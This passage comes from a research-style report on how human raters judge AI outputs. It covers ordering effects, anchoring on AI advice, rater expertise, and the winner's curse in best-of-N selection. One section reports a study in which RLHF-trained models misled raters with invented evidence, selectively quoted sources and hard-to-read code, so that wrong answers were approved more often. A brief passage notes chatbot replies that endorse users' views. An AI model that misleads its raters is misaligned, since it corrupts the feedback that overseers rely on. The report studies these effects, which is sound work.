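The easiest remedy for position effects is to randomize the order of the answers. Suppose nine raters judge the pair in the earlier table, and each adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first. If all nine see the worse answer first, the majority picks the better one only 7% of the time. If the order is randomized separately for each rater, the majority picks the better one 76% of the time. Randomizing turns a shared error into a random one, which averaging can reduce, though it doesn't make any single rater more accurate.

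Presenting replies in a fixed order can badly distort a test. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a program trained to predict people's choices appeared about 95% accurate when the preferred reply always came first. With random order it would have scored 57%, because it had mostly learned to favour the first reply.

Random order helps less when a developer has only one rating per pair, as in many preference datasets. It balances the errors across the dataset, but each label may still reflect the order in which the two outputs appeared. The same applies to items scored in sequence. Wang and Pananjady point out that a random running order is fair on average but does not help a competitor who draws a bad place in the one competition that counts.

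A remedy that requires more ratings is to show each pair in both orders and keep it only if the same answer wins twice. In the Bradley-Terry model, this completely removes the position effect from the remaining pairs, as long as the two judgements are independent. When one answer is better by 1 point, it wins 88% of the consistent pairs, however much raters favour one position. But position bias increases the number of pairs discarded. The two judgements match on 61% of such pairs if position has no effect, but on only 29% if being first is worth 2 points.

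Human raters who see a pair in both orders may remember their first answer, so it is safer to give the two orders to different people or leave time between them. Averaging the two results without discarding any pairs is less effective. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which used AI judges with a strong position bias, averaging over both orders pushed the measured preferences towards 50%.

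The obvious defence against anchoring on a suggestion is to have people judge before they see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people to judge the guilt of defendants in three invented criminal cases, with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was wrong in the third case, where 66% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

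But the gain disappeared if people could revise their answer. When those who had judged first saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or modify it, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% at the same step among people who saw the advice from the start. That difference could be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had similar results. A developer who wants an independent rating should therefore keep the first judgement even if the rater later revises it.

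Only 25 of the 150 people in this experiment accepted the AI's wrong advice. Most of the others who missed the right answer chose "medium" probability of guilt, as if compromising between the evidence and the AI's advice. These results do not support the claim in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post about AI judges, which cites the research as evidence that people usually agree blindly with an AI's assessment.

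Experts may hold to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's conclusions from the start, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who judged first rarely changed their minds and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task. But the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so judging first also meant ignoring some good advice. Judging first is still worthwhile when the ratings will be used to test an AI, because the test needs opinions the AI did not influence.

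The evidence for asking one question per screen is mixed. In the chatbot study by Santhanam and colleagues, the reference reply raised mean ratings by 14 points when both questions were on one screen and by 8 when they were on separate screens. But without a reference reply, the consistency of coherence ratings was 0.15 with separate screens and 0.76 with a shared screen.

Kern and colleagues ran a larger test, in which 917 people labelled 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, using five screen layouts. When both questions were on one screen, people marked 52% of tweets as offensive. When the questions were on separate screens, they marked between 54% and 59%, depending on the order. The share marked as hate speech also rose, from 27% to between 28% and 34%.

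The researchers then trained a model on the labels from each layout and tested all five models on the combined labels from every layout. The model trained on shared-screen labels was the least accurate at predicting offensive language, at 77% against 79% to 80% for the others, but not at predicting hate speech. Since four of the five layouts used separate screens, the combined test labels favoured models trained on those layouts. The study shows that layout changes the labels, but it does not show which layout produces the most accurate ones.

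Studies still commonly ask raters related questions on the same screen. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 students and graduates compared AI-written answers with real posts from a discussion platform. The researchers randomised the display order and hid which answer came from the AI. But they asked on the same page which answer looked more human and which one the rater would rather endorse, and told raters to treat the two questions separately. A rater who has just decided that one answer is human may find that hard.

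## Raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge

A rater may not know which of two answers is correct, even if the developer randomises their order and hides every suggestion. Someone without medical training who compares two answers about a drug dose can look the dose up, which is slow, or guess. They can also judge the answers by how confident, long and fluent they are, and by whether they fit what the rater already believes. Unlike the random errors from guessing, errors from these cues are shared, because other raters see the same confident wording and draw the same conclusion.

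A small addition to the Bradley-Terry model shows how lack of knowledge changes the result. Suppose the gap that a rater perceives between two answers is

perceived gap = w × (quality gap) + (1 − w) × (cue gap)

where w is close to 1 for a rater who can check the content and close to 0 for one who can't. In the table, the right answer is 2 points better in quality, but the wrong one looks 1 point better on cues.

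| Weight on true quality (w) | One rater picks the right answer | Majority of nine picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 27% |

Extra raters help when they know something about the subject. When they know very little, nine of them do worse than one.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how confident wording affects raters. They had chatbots summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the chatbots hidden instructions to write cautiously in some cases and assertively in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves.

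| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers' figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers in each style and, as they acknowledge, their own labels may be biased. But the two groups differed far too much on the assertive answers for the small sample to explain it.

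Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but this was evidently not enough. The pay may help explain why. Workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, £0.60 covers less than three minutes of work to look for seven kinds of error in two answers. A developer who wants raters to check sources probably has to pay for the time it takes, and could ask for a link to each source as proof.

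Asking raters about accuracy separately didn't fully isolate it from other qualities either. Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can still be true. Refusing to answer lowered a chatbot's overall quality score much more than a factual error did. Raters also preferred longer answers until the text became repetitive.

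Answers that fit a rater's expectations also have an advantage. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India with two chatbots, Max, which prescribed medication, and Verity, which declined to. The 50 participants with less education tended to prefer Max, while the 50 with more education tended to prefer Verity. Participants expected a request for medical advice to end in treatment, so Verity's refusal to prescribe could look like a failure to help. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which chatbot is better by recruiting from different groups, although education is not the same as medical knowledge.

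### Lay raters and professionals

Some of the best evidence on what expertise adds comes from machine translation, where developers can hire professionals who do the same job as the machine. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new ratings of translations from a 2020 competition. For Chinese to English, they compared translations from eight machine systems with two human translations.

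Crowdworkers and professional translators rated translations on the same seven-point scale. The crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and the human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked the human translations first and second. The crowdworkers barely distinguished between all ten sources of translations, giving them average scores from 4.83 to 5.11. Some of the disagreement between the two groups may be random error, because one crowdworker rated each sentence, compared with three professionals.

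Freitag and colleagues also tested written criteria. A separate group of professionals marked every error by type and severity, with most major errors counting five times as much as minor ones. They ranked the systems similarly to the professionals who had only given scores, so expertise affected the ranking more than the criteria did. The criteria did make the gap between human and machine translations clearer. They may also protect unusual but correct translations, because a rater who dislikes one has to point to an error.

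The crowdworkers' mistakes seem to have mostly favored machine translations. In the English-to-German test, professionals ranked one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, above every machine system, while crowdworkers ranked two machine systems above it. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to a preference for literal translations, which are easier to check. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an older study covering 11 languages. In every language pair, crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did.

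Lay raters also miss things in the output of recent models. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It replied once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. When it replied as a friend, it more often endorsed the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, and less often suggested another way of seeing it.

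Chi and colleagues gave 94 lay raters a checklist that included this kind of endorsement. About three of them rated each reply, and the majority caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Lay raters may miss a larger share in practice, because the instances both experts spotted were probably the clearest ones. The lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, with average scores between 2.73 and 2.87 out of 4. The researchers acknowledge that endorsing someone's view is not always a mistake, so the result shows that lay raters overlook a feature a developer may care about, but not that they prefer worse replies.

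*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar result. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged a reply to be dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% figure doesn't show how often a majority of crowdworkers would be wrong, because the chance of at least one differing from the experts rises with the number of crowdworkers.

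### Training that exploits what raters miss

Most of these studies used models that had not been trained to win the approval of the raters judging them. Preference training rewards whatever raters approve of, including errors they can't see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects raters' accuracy.

In one task, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model chose one of two options and wrote an argument for it. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the right answers and compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning. The table covers only questions that the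 model got wrong both times.

| Task | What the reward was based on | Raters approved the wrong answer before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Votes on general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. A developer relying on these raters would have concluded that the models had improved.

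The raters' comments help explain why. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. It also quoted real parts of the passage selectively, which could mislead even a rater who checked the source. The programs were also harder to read after training, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

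Wen and colleagues used small, older models, so the size of the effect may be different today. The programming reward came from simple tests rather than human ratings. The researchers chose these tests because their raters tended to check programs that way, and the test results matched the raters' verdicts fairly well. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

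The study provides only indirect evidence on whether giving raters more time would help. People with no time limit made the judgements behind the second reading reward, and training on that reward still made wrong answers more convincing. All the raters who tested the finished models worked under time limits, so the experiment can't show how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

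### Deadlines and working conditions

Commercial raters may have even less opportunity to check. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the people who rated Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. In some cases, the guidelines told them to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in Google's training documents involved judging advice on doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

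In 2025, ten people who rated Google's AI told The Guardian that they worked in isolation under increasingly tight deadlines and felt the product was unsafe for users. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces part of that report. Half a dozen people who had worked for GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, told The Christian Science Monitor that the company did not treat them as respected professionals. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025).

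These accounts come from workers who chose to speak to reporters, and they don't include error rates, but they suggest that some raters work in conditions that encourage judging by cues.

After some raters objected to a policy change that affected technical answers, Google defended the practice by saying that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, Android Authority reports. Someone with no medical knowledge can judge whether an answer about lisinopril is clear. But if the rater records only one overall preference, the developer can't tell whether it reflects clarity or a belief that the dose is right. Separate questions about clarity and accuracy, with "I can't judge this" as an option, would at least let the developer see which ratings to ignore.

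### Specialists who disagree

Specialists can remove errors that come from ignorance, but they don't always share a standard. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to use shared written criteria to rate 360 answers to invented mental health prompts. The answers came from GPT-5 and three other models. The consistency between the psychiatrists' ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes could do the most damage.

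Much of the disagreement was systematic, with gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and a third paid particular attention to culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging their scores produces a compromise that hides these differences. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, but their disagreement shows that professional training and shared criteria don't guarantee agreement.

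A larger panel can produce a stable average without resolving such differences. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each simulated counselling session. On four of the five scales, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26, but the panel's average had a reliability of roughly 0.8. Another panel of similar experts would therefore probably give similar averages, even if its members wanted different things from a counsellor.

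Even translators, who largely agreed about which systems were best, often disagreed about individual sentences. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would take about 950 professional ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Specialists are therefore easier to justify for testing finished models than for rating the very large datasets used in training.

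### Correcting the examples instead

If better raters are unavailable, a developer can change what the ratings are used for. Before preference training, developers usually train a model on example answers, often written by people. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens when both these examples and the preference comparisons are unreliable.

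In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for an unreliable person. It wrote the example answers and made the comparisons used to train a larger model on school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The larger model learned some of the small model's mistakes from the examples but still did better than it.

DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons, then brought little or no improvement. On the mathematics task, it helped when the comparisons were always right, so the unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem. DPO has a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. A loose limit let the model learn the errors in the comparisons, while a strict limit kept it from changing enough to unlearn the errors in the examples.

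Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to correct the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace examples that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with those where the rater is most confident.
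5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, then repeat.

The table shows the larger model's accuracy on the mathematics task.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO, a version designed for wrong labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Label refinement also beat DPO on the other tasks, by modest margins. Ye and colleagues suggest that methods like cDPO helped little because they assume random errors, whereas the small model's mistakes followed patterns.

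Ye and colleagues say that refinement improves the examples as long as the rater picks the better answer more than half the time, but this also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose a rater is right 60% of the time, and that among 100 examples, 10 wrong ones have correct replacements and 10 correct ones have wrong replacements. The rater fixes six and spoils four. But if 20 correct examples have wrong replacements, the rater fixes six and spoils eight. The method works when models trained on flawed examples write better answers than those in the examples, as they tended to do here. The comparisons still mattered, because accuracy fell when the researchers replaced examples without comparing the answers first.

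Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers, and other raters had up to a minute for each comparison. They were not allowed to look anything up. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and a rater replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds, refinement again did better than DPO, as judged by GPT-4o.

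The human study's results looked most like the simulation in which the examples were unreliable but the comparisons were accurate, which suggests that people could compare these answers fairly well even in a hurry. The study therefore supports using comparisons to repair poor examples, but it doesn't show that the method works when raters lack the knowledge to tell which answer is better. The researchers also tested only DPO, not training with a separate reward model.

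### When the model knows more than the rater

Refinement can fail if raters are wrong more often than right. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading tests, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. They judged single answers rather than pairs, but raters who misjudged pairs that often would probably make a set of examples worse. For some questions, there may also be no specialist who can judge the answer from its text.

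One way to help these raters is to have an AI write a critique that points out possible flaws. A rater who cannot find a mistake in a long program may be able to confirm one when the critique points to a particular line. Ye and colleagues cite research in which AI critics found flaws in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI help for raters, including critiques, had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

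False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and the critic flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 sound answers. More than two-thirds of its flags are then wrong. The flags still help a rater who can check them, because the rater examines 26 specific claims instead of 100 whole answers. Raters who can't check the flags have to judge how convincing each critique sounds, and may just accept it, as people often accept other AI suggestions.

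For some tasks, a developer can check the result instead of asking a rater's opinion, for example by running a thorough set of tests on a program. Mental health advice has no such test, and even an expert can't see its effects by reading it. Jafari and colleagues point out that these effects unfold over months or years, and that the same reply may help one person and harm another.

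## What happens when the best of several outputs is picked on noisy ratings

In best-of-N selection, the top-rated answer may rank first because it is good or because rating errors favoured it. On average it is worse than its rating suggests. How much worse depends on the size of the errors, the number of answers and whether raters make the same mistakes.

### The selection formula

Suppose that

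rating = true quality + error

where both follow normal distributions (bell curves) and the error is unrelated to quality. Let s be the spread of true quality among a model's answers to a prompt and e the spread of the error. Spread means standard deviation, so about two-thirds of answers fall within one spread of the average. The rating could be one person's mark, an average of several people's marks or a reward model's score.

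Four steps give the expected result of keeping the top-rated answer:

1. Error adds to the variation in ratings, so their spread is √(s² + e²).
2. The highest of N ratings is, on average, κ of these spreads above the mean. Here κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. It has nothing to do with the kappa that measures agreement between raters.
3. The reliability of the ratings, h² = s² / (s² + e²), is the share of their variation that comes from true quality. On average, the same share of an answer's lead in the ratings is real.
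4. Multiplying the winner's lead by h² gives its true advantage over an average answer.

So

promised gain = κ × √(s² + e²)

true gain = h² × κ × √(s² + e²) = κ × s × √h²

The value of κ is 1.03 for 4 answers, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 therefore less than doubles the gain.

With 16 answers and s = e = 1, picking the top-rated answer would give a gain of 1.77 points over the average if ratings were perfect. The noisy ratings have a reliability of 0.5, so the true gain is 1.77 × √0.5 = 1.25 points. The winner's rating is 2.50 points above average, so half of its apparent advantage comes from rating error.

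If four raters judge each answer and err independently, averaging their ratings cuts the spread of the error from 1 to 0.5. Reliability rises to 0.8, and the true gain rises to 1.58.

If raters also share an error, again with a spread of 1, such as a common taste for fluent prose that helps some answers and hurts others, averaging their ratings doesn't reduce it.

| Raters per answer | True gain | Promised gain | True gain with shared error | Promised gain with shared error |
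|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.02 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 1.18 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 1.82 | 1.23 | 2.54 |
| No limit | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

When raters share an error, adding raters cannot raise the true gain above 1.25, which a single rater achieves without shared error. The gain measured by the ratings also remains at least twice the true gain, even when the raters agree almost perfectly.

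The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of ratings. Suppose a developer can afford 64 ratings, new answers cost nothing and there is no shared error. The true gain is 1.00 from rating 4 answers 16 times each, 1.58 from rating 16 answers four times each, 1.69 from rating 32 answers twice each, and 1.66 from rating 64 answers once each. So it often makes sense to rate more answers fewer times each. But the winner among 64 answers rated once each has a promised gain of 3.31, about twice its true gain, so its rating is a poor guide to how good it is.

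### The winner's curse

The top-scoring candidate tends to be worse than its score, a problem known as the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. An executive who always picks the investment with the highest estimated value should expect it to return less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. Later work often calls both problems the winner's curse.

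In their simplest example, three options are equally good, so there is nothing to gain from choosing among them, and each estimate has an error spread of 1. The highest estimate still exceeds the option's true value by 0.85 on average, and by 1.54 when there are ten options. The formula above gives the same figures when s = 0.

The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof:

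1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option.
2. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average.
3. The truly best option is at least as good as the winner.

So, on average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

The overestimate shrinks when the options clearly differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in that paper's simulation. When three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the winner by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, up from the 0.22 first reported. When they are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. The overestimate is therefore largest when a developer picks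 among many answers of similar quality.

Errors that affect every option equally do less harm than independent errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision-maker will pick an option with an overestimate. If both errors always go the same way, the chance is 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

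Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two problems that the winner's curse can cause: overestimating the chosen option, and losing out by not choosing the best one, which they call regret. In the example with 16 answers and one rater, the rating overstates the winner's quality by 1.25 points, but the winner is only 0.52 points worse than the best answer.

Choosing the best output and estimating how good it is may need different methods. In simulated experiments comparing treatments, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected averages worked best for choosing a treatment, but corrections often gave a better estimate of how well the chosen treatment would do, especially when the treatments were similar.

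Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. In the selection formula, this means multiplying an answer's lead over the average by the reliability of its ratings. The winner's lead of 2.50 becomes 1.25, which is correct on average. The same answer still wins if every answer's ratings are equally reliable.

When some answers' ratings are more reliable than others', adjusting for reliability can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer leads by 2.0 points on a single rating and another leads by 1.5 points on the average of nine. With s = e = 1, their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each lead by its reliability gives 1.0 and 1.35, so the developer should keep the second answer.

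Ben-Haim objects that a decision-maker may not know the distributions this method requires. Shared error makes the problem worse, because a developer who estimates reliability from how much raters disagree will miss the error they share. In the table's row for 16 raters with shared error, the developer would estimate a reliability of 0.97, when it is really 0.48. The developer would then reduce the promised gain only from 2.54 to 2.46, which is still twice the true gain of 1.23.

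### When a few errors are very large

Under a normal distribution, an error of at least five spreads in an answer's favour occurs about once in 3.5 million answers. Extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. In one that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used in a simulation, an error that large occurs about once in 600 answers.

When rating errors are normally distributed, an answer usually needs both high quality and good luck to get a very high rating, because two fairly rare events are more likely together than one extremely rare event. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high rating is more likely to come from a single huge error, so picking from more candidates mostly finds larger errors.

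Kwa and colleagues proved two results for a developer who accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to that of all answers as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted answers keeps rising. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The failure is "catastrophic" when selection ends up bringing no improvement.

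They also simulated best-of-N selection with up to 65,536 candidates. When rating errors were normally distributed, the winner's quality kept rising as candidates were added. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, then began to fall somewhere between 100 and 1,000 candidates. With the most extreme error distribution, it never rose clearly above average. In every case except the most extreme one, the spread of quality was twice the spread of error, which means a reliability of 0.8. A developer whose ratings are quite reliable overall can therefore still get worse results by picking from more candidates.

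*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N selection avoids a severe form of this failure when the tails are only moderately heavy, because the top score grows slowly with N. But a limit on how fast scores grow doesn't guarantee that the selected output's quality grows with them.

It isn't clear how often rating errors are heavy-tailed in practice. A person who marks answers from 1 to 7 can't be wrong by more than six points, so the problem is more likely with reward models, whose scores usually have no fixed limits. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed, including in a test on 16,000 texts written by a language model. This evidence is indirect because they measured the scores, not the errors. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

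A developer can't fix the problem by compressing a reward model's scores into a narrower range afterwards. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, which compression doesn't change.

### When bad answers are harder to judge

Selection can also fail with normally distributed errors if their size depends on output quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-N selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. A wrong answer can get the top score even if wrong answers score lower on average, as long as their scores vary enough.

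Suppose half of a model's answers are right and half are wrong. The right answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because raters give fluent ones high scores and clumsy ones low scores. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one scores higher 67% of the time. But among answers that score above 4, wrong ones outnumber right ones by about 17 to 1. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of a very large number of answers will therefore nearly always keep a wrong one.

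Gui and colleagues worked out what happens to the kept answer as the number of candidates grows. The first three rows cover the case where errors are independent of quality and quality has an upper limit.

| Type of error | True quality of the kept answer |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with somewhat heavier tails than normal | Rises, then levels off |
| Student's t, with heavy tails | Can rise at first, then returns to the average |
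| Normal, but largest for bad answers | Can fall below the average |

In the last case, picking an answer at random would be better than picking the top-rated one.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these failures because they cover all answers, while selection uses only the top few. With 64 candidates, half the time the selected answer's score is in roughly the top 1% of all scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the scores ranked pairs correctly up to 83% of the time, but selection still got worse as candidates were added.

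They also looked for such failures in real data, using 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as average. All six exceptions were in a programming task. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when it chose between two programs and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. With three others, any selection by score was worse than a random pick, and accuracy fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

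In this data, overall ranking accuracy predicted where selection would fail about as well as a test of the top scores did, so the usual accuracy tests give some warning. The results suggest that such failures are uncommon with up to 32 candidates, but they can't show what happens with thousands, where even rarer errors decide the winner. The tasks also had checkable answers, unlike most questions for which developers need human ratings.

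### A direct measurement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The noise in their study comes from small test sets, not human raters. A rewrite can score well because the test happens to contain questions that suit it, just as an answer can score well because its rater happens to be generous.

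In the main study, the models were versions of Qwen2.5. They sorted questions by type, sorted messages from bank customers or solved school mathematics problems. Each model started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." It then repeated the same steps for 20 rounds:

1. Write four new versions of the current instruction.
2. Score each version on a set of 16, 64 or 256 test questions, which stays the same in every round.
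3. Keep the best version if it scores higher than the current instruction.

Hu and Tang used 600 separate questions, which played no part in the selection, to estimate how good an instruction really was.

Hu and Tang first tested their selection formula, which is closely related to the breeder's equation. Animal breeders use that equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. Hu and Tang picked the best rewrite on a small set of questions and measured how much of its lead over the other rewrites remained on different questions. This share corresponds to h² in the breeder's equation. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained, depending on the model and task. The version of the formula that assumes normal distributions predicted the share to within 6 percentage points on average, across nine settings and several test sizes.

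A second check covered rewrites that the models accepted in the main study's first round. The prediction for this check also used results from an earlier pilot.

| Test questions | Average overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The averages match well, but predictions for individual tasks were sometimes wrong by several points. For example, for the bank messages with 16 questions, the formula predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the true overstatement was 12.9.

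The errors were larger by the end of a run, after many choices based on the same questions. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate questions, and with 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the smallest model's score rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while its real accuracy did not improve.

More test questions made the scores more accurate but didn't always lead to better instructions. On the task of sorting questions by type, the smallest model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 test questions to 24.2 with 256, but on the mathematics problems the real gain never exceeded 3.1 points in any version of the experiment.

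Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. One required a statistically significant improvement. For another, they used the pilot results to adjust the scores, much as Smith and Winkler recommend. For a third, they picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

None of these rules reliably beat simply keeping whatever scored higher. With 16 questions, the final instructions were on average 2.1 points worse with the adjusted scores and 1.6 points worse with the two-halves rule, though both differences could be due to chance. When the models sorted questions by type, requiring statistical significance lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points and the larger one's by 12.3, because it rejected too many real improvements.

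One possible reason is that the simple rule automatically becomes stricter, because once an instruction wins with a score inflated by luck, later rewrites have to beat that score. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the effect.

A more successful remedy left the selection unchanged and corrected the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that had not been used in the selection. This removed the overstatement on average and took about a tenth of the resources needed to evaluate the rewrites. The typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still about as large as a typical gain, so they estimate that measuring improvements of a few points would take several hundred unused questions.

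A developer who relies on human ratings could do the same by asking new raters to judge the winner. But Hu and Tang's questions had known answers, while new raters may share the old raters' mistakes. In the earlier example with one rater and a shared error, the winner's promised gain is 3.06. New raters would put the gain at 2.04 on average, because their ratings don't include the first rater's own lucky error. That is still twice the true gain of 1.02, because their ratings do include the shared error.

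*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same problem, where a statistical model is accurate for most treatments but badly wrong about the one it ranks highest. That treatment's estimated benefit is close to the best achievable, but its real benefit is zero. The error persists even when researchers use separate data to choose the treatment and to estimate its benefit, because it comes from the model, not from chance.

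## How rating errors pass into reward models and trained models

The damage that wrong labels do to a reward model depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Errors that are equally likely for all answers often shrink the learned differences between answers, while errors that favour one kind of answer can change which answer the reward model ranks first.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

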